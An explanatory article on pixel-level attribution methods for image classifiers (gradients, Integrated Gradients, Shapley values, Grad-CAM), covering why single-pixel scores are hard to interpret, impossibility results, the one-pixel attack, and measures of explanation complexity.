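# Pixel-level importance scores and why people struggle to understand them

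## What is a pixel-level explanation, and what are the two complaints about it?

A pixel-level explanation gives each pixel of a picture a number, called its importance score or attribution, that describes how much the pixel contributed to the label an image classifier gave the picture. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most software displays the scores as colours laid over the picture, called a heat map or, in many papers, a saliency map. Developers use heat maps to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also computes scores for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, and suggests that retina specialists could consult the map when a grade is borderline.

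### How a picture becomes a class score

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has a typical input format: 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. That comes to 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. The network computes new numbers from these, layer after layer, and ends with one number per class, the class score. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes, so each photograph gets 1,000 class scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

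A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Many explanations address a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If two classes have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score drops to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.95, although its own score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores for this reason when they generated artificial images that score highly for one class.

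A method that works on the raw input scores each of a pixel's three colour values separately, and these scores must be merged into one per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the score with the largest absolute value, while Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues average the three in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022).

### How the methods compute the scores

Suppose for a moment that the class score were a plain weighted sum of the input values. The weights would then show directly which pixels matter. A neural network computes something far less regular, but close to any given picture its class score behaves almost like a weighted sum, and Simonyan and colleagues use the weights of that local approximation. These are the derivatives of the score, collectively the gradient:

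$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input value. A large $M_i$ marks a place where a small change would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map, so the method is fast. Its weakness is visible in a one-input network that Sundararajan and colleagues give as an example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 without it.

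Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output of the classifier at each position. In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, write the score of a patch $p$ as

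$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the picture and $x_{\setminus p}$ the picture with the patch covered. Here a patch receives the score. A pixel has only what it inherits from the patches that cover it.

The grey square stands for missing content, and most methods need some stand-in of this kind. A whole reference input that plays this part is a baseline. Common choices are a black picture, the average of the training pictures (on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, a uniform grey) and a blurred copy of the picture itself. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from the baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the picture $x$, and accumulates the derivatives on the way:

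$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 intermediate pictures are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. For the one-input network above, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

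That agreement holds in general. The Integrated Gradients scores of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output on the picture minus the output on the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the total change along the path is the sum of the changes due to each input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a person read a score as a share of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues used it with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

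Plain gradients and occlusion both lack completeness. Take a model that outputs the product of its two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, at the point where both equal 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2 even though the output changed by only 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½. Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show how strongly the scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from its baseline value. Both sets of scores are complete and correct for their baselines, so a heat map is not fully specified unless its baseline is given.

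Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a classifier the players are the input features. Start from nothing, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\Big].$$

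In this formula, $d$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is an order, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the model's output when only the given features are present. Shapley values are mathematically appealing because they are the only explanations of this additive form that satisfy three conditions together, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced the SHAP methods, proves. The scores must add up to the prediction, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof doesn't specify what "absent" means, so users must still choose a baseline.

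Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Programs instead estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which features can be added, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels. They also show that completeness does not determine how to split the credit. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from 0. They write that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective".

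Grad-CAM is among the best-known heat-map methods, and strictly speaking it does not score pixels at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward computation at the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which registers where in the picture some learned pattern occurs, for example a part of an object. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average derivative $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the grids up, and sets negative results to zero:

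$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

In the two networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues state the size, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the explanation consists of 196 numbers. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture by interpolation. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 256 pixels. The smooth result looks like a map of individual pixels, but its scores are for these larger blocks. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map easily locates the cat in a photograph, but that its coarseness leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

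### The complaint about the single pixel

In *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Li writes that the importance of a single pixel usually conveys little that a person can interpret. Li offers no experiment to support this claim, but uses it to motivate methods that score concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels.

The claim is still plausible. One dark grey pixel in a photograph of a zebra could belong to a stripe, a shadow or a car tyre, so a person who learns its score cannot relate it to anything they know about zebras. The size of the score does not help either. If the scores are complete and the output rose from 0 to 1, the average pixel's share is about 0.00002.

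Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the general requirement behind the complaint. In one of his senses of transparency, every part of a model, including every input, should have its own intuitive explanation. His example is a decision rule about patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with heavily engineered or anonymous features do not meet this requirement. Lipton does not mention pixels there, but they also meet it poorly, because the pixel in row 90, column 140 can show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, while blood pressure means the same thing for every patient.

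### The complaint about the number of features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the other complaint in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that explains a prediction with a short weighted list of words or picture regions. They argue that an explanation has to respect its user's limits. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no one can reasonably expect a user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight. A gradient or a linear model may therefore be interpretable or not, depending on its size and its audience. In their view, specialists may be able to understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay people may prefer a few weighted features.

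The word "significantly" matters because a map of a 224 × 224 picture always contains 50,176 scores, but the complaint would hardly apply if forty of them were large and the rest were close to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues do not measure how many features are too many for a user to understand. They make the length of the list a setting, which could be as large as the user can handle, and set it to ten regions in their example with photographs.

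Lipton supports them with an argument about linear models, which many researchers regard as inherently transparent. He writes that, in the strictest sense, a person understands a model if they can work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, but only within a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is limited. A linear model with enough inputs fails this test and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. At one multiplication per second, a person would need almost 42 hours to work through a linear classifier's calculation for one picture with 150,528 input values.

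This applies to heat maps because a complete set of scores has the form of a linear model. It describes the prediction as the output on the baseline plus one term for each feature present. Simplifying a network into such a sum removes the nonlinearity but still leaves a long expression.

A good reply to this is that people do not read a heat map term by term. *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, lists as a strength of these methods that people can quickly see which regions of an image matter. Lipton himself classes saliency maps as after-the-fact explanations, which can be useful without showing how the model works. But someone who notices a bright region at a glance is not using the individual pixel scores, so this reply does not answer Li's objection about single pixels.

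Li also mentions the number of features, but is concerned that it constrains the "expressiveness" of an explanation. Only the model's inputs can receive scores, and "stripes" is not one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A list of present and absent regions cannot explain this model, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. A richer set of features would ease Li's objection that the available ones are too few to express what matters, but it would worsen the problem Ribeiro and colleagues describe, in which more features matter than the reader can take in.

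### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Both complaints would apply even if every score were exactly right. They concern intelligibility, which is how well the intended user can understand an explanation and draw correct conclusions from it. Faithfulness is a separate property, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for both and treat them as a trade-off. LIME searches for an explanation with a low sum of two penalties, one for departing from the model's behaviour near the given input and one for complexity. They note that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. For a linear classifier with 150,528 weights, the list of all the weights is such a description, but nobody can read it.

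The opposite failure is harder to notice. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, produces detailed maps in which people easily recognise the object. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiment Sarpong and Commey report, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random values, which erased what the networks had learned. The maps looked much the same as before, so they cannot be good evidence of what a trained network relies on. Gevaert and colleagues draw the general lesson that an explanation can make sense to people without being true to the model.

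Looking at an importance map rarely reveals which of the two properties it lacks. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a photograph shows a dog next to a copy of Molnar's book. A network labels it "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and the Grad-CAM map highlights only the area of the book. The map is easy to read, but it may be wrong, or the network may really have relied on the book, and there is no known correct explanation to check it against. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for an experimental test of their own method. They could not separate the scoring method's errors from the model's, so they turned to axioms such as completeness.

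## What does the importance score of a single pixel tell you?

A complete importance score gives a pixel's share of the difference between the model's output on the picture and its output on the baseline. A high score does not imply that the prediction would fail without the pixel, or that brightening the pixel would raise the class score, though both are easy to assume. A few toy models show why neither follows.

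### Four models with the same scores

Take a picture with $n$ pixels, where $n$ is at least 3. Every pixel is on in the picture and off in the baseline. Four models look at it:

- AND outputs 1 only if all pixels are on, and otherwise 0.
- OR outputs 1 if at least one pixel is on.
- Majority outputs 1 if more than half of the pixels are on.
- Mean outputs the fraction of pixels that are on.

Each model outputs 1 on the picture and 0 on the baseline. In each, the pixels are also interchangeable, because swapping two of them never changes the output. Shapley values treat interchangeable features alike, so all pixels get the same score $\phi$, and completeness then fixes its size:

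$$n\phi = f(x) - f(x') = 1 - 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The four models therefore have identical heat maps. Any other complete method that gives interchangeable pixels equal scores produces the same heat maps. Integrated Gradients also produces them once the sudden jumps in the first three models are smoothed into steep slopes.

A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the pixels are switched on one at a time in a random order. The output of AND jumps from 0 to 1 when the last pixel comes on, the output of OR when the first does, and the output of Majority when the count passes half. Each pixel is equally likely to be in any position, so it causes the jump with probability $1/n$, and its Shapley value is $1/n$ for all three functions. The functions differ only in when the jump happens, and averaging over the orders removes that information.

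Other methods distinguish some of the models. The gradient requires pixel values between off and on, so the first three models now count a pixel as on when its brightness exceeds 0.5, and Mean averages the brightnesses.

| Model | Shapley value of a pixel | Drop in output when one pixel is removed | Gradient at the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $1/n$ | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $1/n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | $1/n$ | 0 | 0 |
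| Mean | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

With $n = 50{,}176$ pixels, each pixel again has the same score, about 0.00002, in all four models. In AND, removing any one pixel changes the output from 1 to 0. In OR, removing 50,175 of them has no effect. The output of Majority doesn't change until 25,088 pixels are removed, and the output of Mean falls by about 0.00002 with each pixel removed. Even with all 50,176 correct Shapley values, you couldn't tell which of these models they came from.

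A pixel's importance score means something different under each method. The Shapley value divides the credit for the output among the pixels, but doesn't show how they work together. Removing one pixel shows whether the output would change if that pixel alone were missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into a single framework based on removal and traces the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in one circumstance. Removing one pixel identifies AND, where every pixel is necessary, but gives 0 for both OR and Majority, where the remaining pixels are enough. It also doesn't show what happens when several pixels are removed together. The gradient measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change in brightness. It is zero almost everywhere for the three threshold models,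 so it identifies Mean but doesn't show the effect of any change large enough to cross a threshold.

We could separate all four models with a second test, in which we switch on one pixel alone and record the output. The output is 0 for AND and Majority, 1 for OR, and $1/n$ for Mean, and the removal test already distinguishes AND from Majority. But this works only because there are so few candidates. A model that needs two thirds of the pixels would give the same results as Majority on both tests.

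The same problem can arise in real photographs, where pixels are not interchangeable and heat maps are not uniform. It requires only that groups of pixels work together in different ways. Suppose a model's output is half the AND of 100 pixels on a dog's ear plus half the OR of 100 pixels on its collar. Each of these 200 pixels has a Shapley value of 0.005, and the rest of the picture has a value of zero. The heat map correctly shows that the ear and the collar matter, but they appear equally bright even though removing a single ear pixel would halve the output and removing 99 of the collar pixels would not change it.

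Shapley values can also differ from other reasonable ideas of what matters. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare them with rule-based explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that fixes the prediction. They prove that for any number of features there are yes-or-no functions on which Shapley values mislead about relevance. For example, suppose a model computes the OR of two pixels, and the first is on and the second off. The first pixel alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant in this sense. If the Shapley calculation treats a missing pixel as equally likely to be on or off, the first pixel scores only 3/8, and the second scores −1/8 despite being irrelevant.

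Huang and Marques-Silva take such cases as decisive arguments against Shapley values as a foundation for explanations, which seems too strong for this example. With the first pixel unknown, learning that the second is off does lower the expected output, so −1/8 correctly answers a question about averages. It misleads when someone reads it as showing which pixels are needed for the prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue similarly that when methods disagree, asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

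### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

The toy models show that four particular models can have the same scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, gives a much more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. A method is linear if adding two models together adds their scores, and doubling a model's output doubles its scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

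Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can infer from such scores about the model's behaviour near the picture, such as whether the class score would rise if a pixel became a little brighter, or whether the model responds to a feature at all. They prove that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at such questions if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Roughly, the condition is that for any behaviour near the picture, the class also contains models that behave the same way there but differently further away.

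The reason is a mismatch between the places where the scores and the question look. A complete score depends on the output at the baseline, which may be a black picture far from the photograph, while the user asks about small changes to the photograph. Take any model $f$, and let $x_j$ be the brightness of one pixel in the photograph and $x'_j$ its brightness in the baseline. Now add a function $g$ that depends on this pixel alone. Near $x_j$ it is zero, and at $x'_j$ it equals some number $c$. The new model $f+g$ behaves exactly like $f$ on the photograph and on all pictures close to it. By linearity, the pixel's new score is its old score plus its score for $g$. Since $g$ depends on no other pixel, the others score zero for it, and completeness gives the whole difference to this one:

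$$\phi_j(f+g) = \phi_j(f) + g(x_j) - g(x'_j) = \phi_j(f) - c.$$

Because $c$ can be any number, we can give the pixel any score without changing how the model treats the photograph or its neighbours.

Suppose the baseline brightness is 0, the pixel's brightness is 0.5, and its score is 0.3. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 at brightness 0 to 0.3 at brightness 0.5, and keeps rising. In another, it rises to 0.4 at brightness 0.4, then falls, passing 0.3 at brightness 0.5. Brightening the pixel a little raises the first output and lowers the second. The pixel's score is the same in both models, so a rule such as "a score above 0.1 means that brightening helps" must give the same answer for both, and it is wrong for one of them. If a rule answers at random, it gives "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its chances of being right on the two add up to 1, as they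 would for a coin toss.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) state in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that, under such general assumptions, a large positive score is not enough to conclude that the feature is important for the prediction.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that every heat map of every network misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about the average case, and in their experiments with pixel scores the methods also performed close to random guessing. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived models. The theorem covers only the version of SHAP that fills in missing features without regard to the values of the remaining features.

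Linear models are an exception. Their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the score of an input is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight and predict the effect of any change to the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to models that are nearly linear. If a method is complete and linear, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and is not overly sensitive to small changes in the model, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and the curvature of the model. The scores are therefore informative for a gently curved model with few inputs, but an image classifier has about 150,000 inputs, so the bound guarantees little about its scores.

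The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. If a network is linear throughout the region a user cares about, the gradient correctly describes how the output responds there, and Bilodeau and colleagues include a case in which it succeeds. Their main practical advice is to start with a specific question and test it directly on the model. Someone who wants to know whether the class score rises when a patch gets brighter can brighten the patch by various amounts and run the model each time. Bilodeau and colleagues find that this simple approach can outperform many scoring methods that are more complex.

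### Attempts to get around the theorem

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness is too restrictive, and they build scores that keep linearity without it. In their two-feature version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other ranges over all values. For a picture of two pixels, both on, each pixel scores 1/2 under AND, 1 under OR and 3/4 under Mean, so these scores separate models that Shapley values cannot. However, the scores are no longer shares of the output, since the two pixels' scores under OR add up to 2 while the output is 1. For a photograph, the same averaging would hold one pixel fixed while 50,175 others took random values, so almost every picture in the average would be static, unlike the network's training data.

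*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Before seeing the explanation, the person knows that the model belongs to some family and gives a certain output on this input. The explanation rules out every model in the family that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining set of models is also less complex, using a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. In the toy example, Shapley values of $1/n$ would not rule out AND, OR, Majority or Mean.

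By this standard, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general. The slope at one point rules out some functions, but the remaining functions can still behave in nearly all the ways the original family could, because a smooth function can bend sharply nearby. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP scores do if we know that the tree is shallow. Limiting the depth excludes functions such as AND and OR of $n$ inputs, which need a tree with $n$ levels. The developer can also make an explanation informative by showing that it stays the same throughout a region around the input.

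Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave images to future research, but they note a pattern in image classification that fits their theory. Gradient maps of ordinary networks are often noisy, while those of networks trained to resist small disturbances are often readable. This suggests that a score in a heat map can be more informative when there is also evidence of how the network behaves on similar pictures.

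Two other papers extend the case against scoring features separately. Both compare their results with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, and neither disputes it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the problem arises in complex models with many bends. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features also fail to represent certain very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features, while scores for groups can represent them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can meet several reasonable demands at once, including agreement between different trained models. It presents this result as complementary to the earlier theorem, which constrains linear methods. Correlation is normal in photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

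### Pixel scores do not accumulate across pictures

You can learn a lot from a thousand scores for the same feature, even if you learn little from one. This works well with tables of patient data. If a model's scores for blood pressure are high in most patients over 60 and near zero in the others, a doctor learns something about the model that no single patient's explanation would show. Covert and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, from local ones, which concern one prediction. Global explanations rely on the feature meaning the same thing in every row of the table.

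Pixels lack this constancy. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) note in *MorphoSHAP* that pixels of different images have no direct correspondence. If one position shows a dog's nose in the first photograph and grass in the next, with scores of 0.001 and −0.001, the average of zero describes neither. The same problem can arise with two copies of one photograph. If one copy is shifted ten pixels to the left, a good classifier will still label it "dog", but every coordinate now holds a different part of the picture, so the two sets of scores differ at nearly every position.

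This also limits what a person can apply to the next picture. Someone who learns that high blood pressure raised a patient's risk score might expect the same for other patients, and more cases can confirm or refute that. But learning that pixel 20,300 raised the dog score by 0.001 gives them no expectation about any other photograph. To generalise from a heat map, the user has to look at the picture underneath, recognise a nose there, and form a hypothesis about noses. The scores only show where the important pixels are, so the user has to supply this hypothesis and can't use the scores to check it.

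Averaging many heat maps usually produces a pattern, but it tends to reflect how people take photographs. They put their subject in the middle of the frame, so the average map is bright in the middle, whatever the model has learned about the subject. The exceptions are collections whose pictures share a layout, such as handwritten digits centred in a box, brain scans aligned to a common template, or frames from a fixed security camera. In these collections, a coordinate refers to roughly the same thing in each picture, so its average score can be meaningful.

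Prabhakaran and colleagues score shapes instead of single pixels. Each shape has a size class and a geometric name, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure, because a small circle can be compared with small circles in other pictures. They add that arbitrary superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, are no easier to match across pictures than single pixels.

### When one pixel does change the label

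In one well-known case, a single pixel matters a great deal. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, looked for pictures that a network would mislabel after a change to just one pixel. Their program used only the network's output probabilities. It started with 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour, and combined them into new ones for up to 100 rounds, keeping those that brought the network closer to an error.

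The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. In a version that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures, changing one pixel changed the label of 64% to 73% of the photographs, depending on the network. On the original collection, under tighter conditions, the rate was 23% to 35%. The rate fell to 16% on larger pictures, which were ImageNet photographs scaled to 227 × 227 pixels and tested on AlexNet, an early image network. The average probability of the wrong label there was only 23%. These networks date from the 2010s, so the rates can't be used to judge current models, but one pixel out of 51,529 can decide a label.

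The attack does not imply that a good heat map would reveal important single pixels, because the attack and the score concern different changes. Su and colleagues let the chosen pixel change to any colour, so a dark green pixel in a meadow can become pure yellow. An importance score compares the pixel's actual colour with a baseline colour such as grey, and neither of these colours needs to have any effect on the model's output.

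A pixel can have a low or zero importance score and still be able to change the output. An extreme example is a model that outputs 0 if any pixel is pure yellow and 1 otherwise. If neither the photograph nor the grey baseline contains pure yellow, and no mixture of the two does, then Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the gradient all give every pixel a score of exactly zero. These scores are correct, yet turning any pixel pure yellow would flip the output. Similarly, a single pixel can change AND's prediction, although every pixel has a Shapley value of only 0.00002.

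The attack is better described in terms of a sensitive spot than a single pixel, because the pixel that the search found is one of several that would have worked. In a follow-up, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) moved successful changes to other pixels. The same change hardly ever worked at a random position in the picture, but it often worked on one of the eight adjacent pixels, and did so about equally well in different networks. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the areas of the picture that feed particular units inside the network. The successful changes also tended to lie near the centre of the picture.

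They also traced how the change spreads from layer to layer. In one successful attack on ResNet, a deep image network, the change began at a single point and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. But some changes that failed to alter the label spread just as strongly. One of these lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, and another lowered it only from 100% to 99%. The averages for the 318 successful attempts and the 682 failed ones looked very similar. So tracing one pixel's influence in detail did not explain why the label changed in some pictures but not others.

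The attack tests whether any change to a single pixel can alter this label. Su and colleagues ran the network up to about 40,000 times on variants of one picture, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The result is valuable for security, but you learn almost nothing from it about why the network called the original photograph a horse, because the yellow pixel was not in that photograph.

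## How many pixels does a prediction depend on, and can the list be cut short?

Researchers estimate how many pixels a prediction depends on either from the scores alone, by measuring how widely they are spread, or by removing pixels and running the model again. For the same heat map, the estimates can range from one pixel to all of them. Changing a single pixel can sometimes change the predicted label, but we can't infer from this how many pixels the original prediction depended on.

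### How widely the scores spread

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure the complexity of an explanation by its entropy. They first turn each score $\phi_i$ into a share of the total, ignoring its sign, and then compute the entropy $H$ of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If one pixel has all the importance, the entropy $H$ is 0. If all $d$ scores are equal, each share is $1/d$ and the entropy is $\ln d$, its maximum. Equal scores on 50,176 pixels give $\ln 50{,}176 \approx 10.82$, and equal scores on ten regions give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The exponential $e^H$ is easier to read because it turns these values back into 50,176 and 10. For unequal scores, it gives the effective number of features, which is the number of equally important features that would have the same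 entropy.

The effective number can be much larger than the number of pixels most people would say matter, because a long tail of tiny scores raises the entropy even when each score is too small to see on the map. Suppose forty pixels share 90% of the importance equally and the other 50,136 share the remaining 10% equally. The effective number is then about 113. If a single pixel has half the importance and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is 448.

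Averaging several heat maps, a common way to reduce noise, can raise the entropy too. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, whose scores are −1 and 0 in one explanation and 0 and 1 in the other. Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose ways of combining explanations that move towards the average only as far as they can while keeping the entropy low.

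Another common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives this formula for heat maps:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where $|\phi|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, again without its sign. The index is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the importance.

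Entropy and the Gini index can disagree, because the Gini index depends on the fraction of features that matter rather than their number. If $m$ of $d$ features have equal scores and the rest have zero, the Gini index is $1 - m/d$. For 5,000 equally important pixels out of 50,176, it is 0.90, which looks concentrated, while for ten equally important regions out of ten it is 0. The entropy is 8.52 for the pixels and 2.30 for the regions. Entropy is the better guide here for someone who has to go through the items.

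Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the Gini index to test whether adversarial training could shorten explanations. In this method, a network learns from pictures that the training program has slightly altered to cause errors. The average Gini index of the Integrated Gradients maps rose by 0.06 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), the index rose by 0.06 and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. If all the important pixels had equal scores, a rise of 0.08 would mean about 80 fewer of them among the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, which would still leave a long list.

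Chalasani and colleagues also point out that most of an MNIST picture is black, so even an ordinary network can get a high Gini index on MNIST. A black baseline can also make a map look sparse, because Integrated Gradients then gives every black pixel a score of zero, whether or not the network relies on it. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes baselines made by an image generator, found that maps with a zero baseline were about as sparse as those of the best methods, but suggests that this was partly because they wrongly hid key features.

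Neither measure depends on where the pixels are. If 1,024 pixels are equally important and the rest score zero, the entropy is 6.93 whether they form a 32 × 32 block over a dog's face or lie scattered across the whole picture. A person would see one patch in the first map and speckle in the second. Another measure of complexity, the heat map's compressed file size, does depend on the arrangement. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such measures, calls entropy convenient to compute but leaves open whether it matches how people think of complexity.

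Entropy also depends on the unit of attribution. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that process documents. It added up the pixel scores within small patches before measuring complexity, because methods that score whole patches would otherwise have had an advantage over methods that score pixels. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 picture has 196 units, and the highest possible entropy falls from 10.82 to 5.28. LIME and occlusion gave some of the least complex explanations, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, gave by far the most complex. But on a separate measure of sparseness, most differences between methods were not statistically significant.

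### A measure that uses the model

You can calculate entropy and the Gini index without running the model, so neither can tell you how many pixels keep the prediction in place. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose effective complexity for this purpose. Let $M_k$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores. Hold these fixed, let all the others vary, and calculate the expected error $\ell$ compared with the original prediction. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ that keeps this error below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

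$$k^* = \min\big\{k : \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_{M_k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big)\big] < \epsilon\big\}.$$

The toy models AND, OR and Majority show how much this adds. With 50,176 pixels, all three have the same uniform heat map and so the same entropy of 10.82. Suppose each free pixel is on or off with equal probability and we tolerate a wrong output 1% of the time. AND has an effective complexity of 50,176, because even one free pixel would change the output to 0 half the time. OR has an effective complexity of 1, the lowest value the definition allows. Majority needs about 520 fixed pixels, since roughly half of the others will be on anyway.

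Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez suggest using such measures to choose a few explanations worth testing on people, not to replace user studies.

### How much of a photograph a classifier can do without

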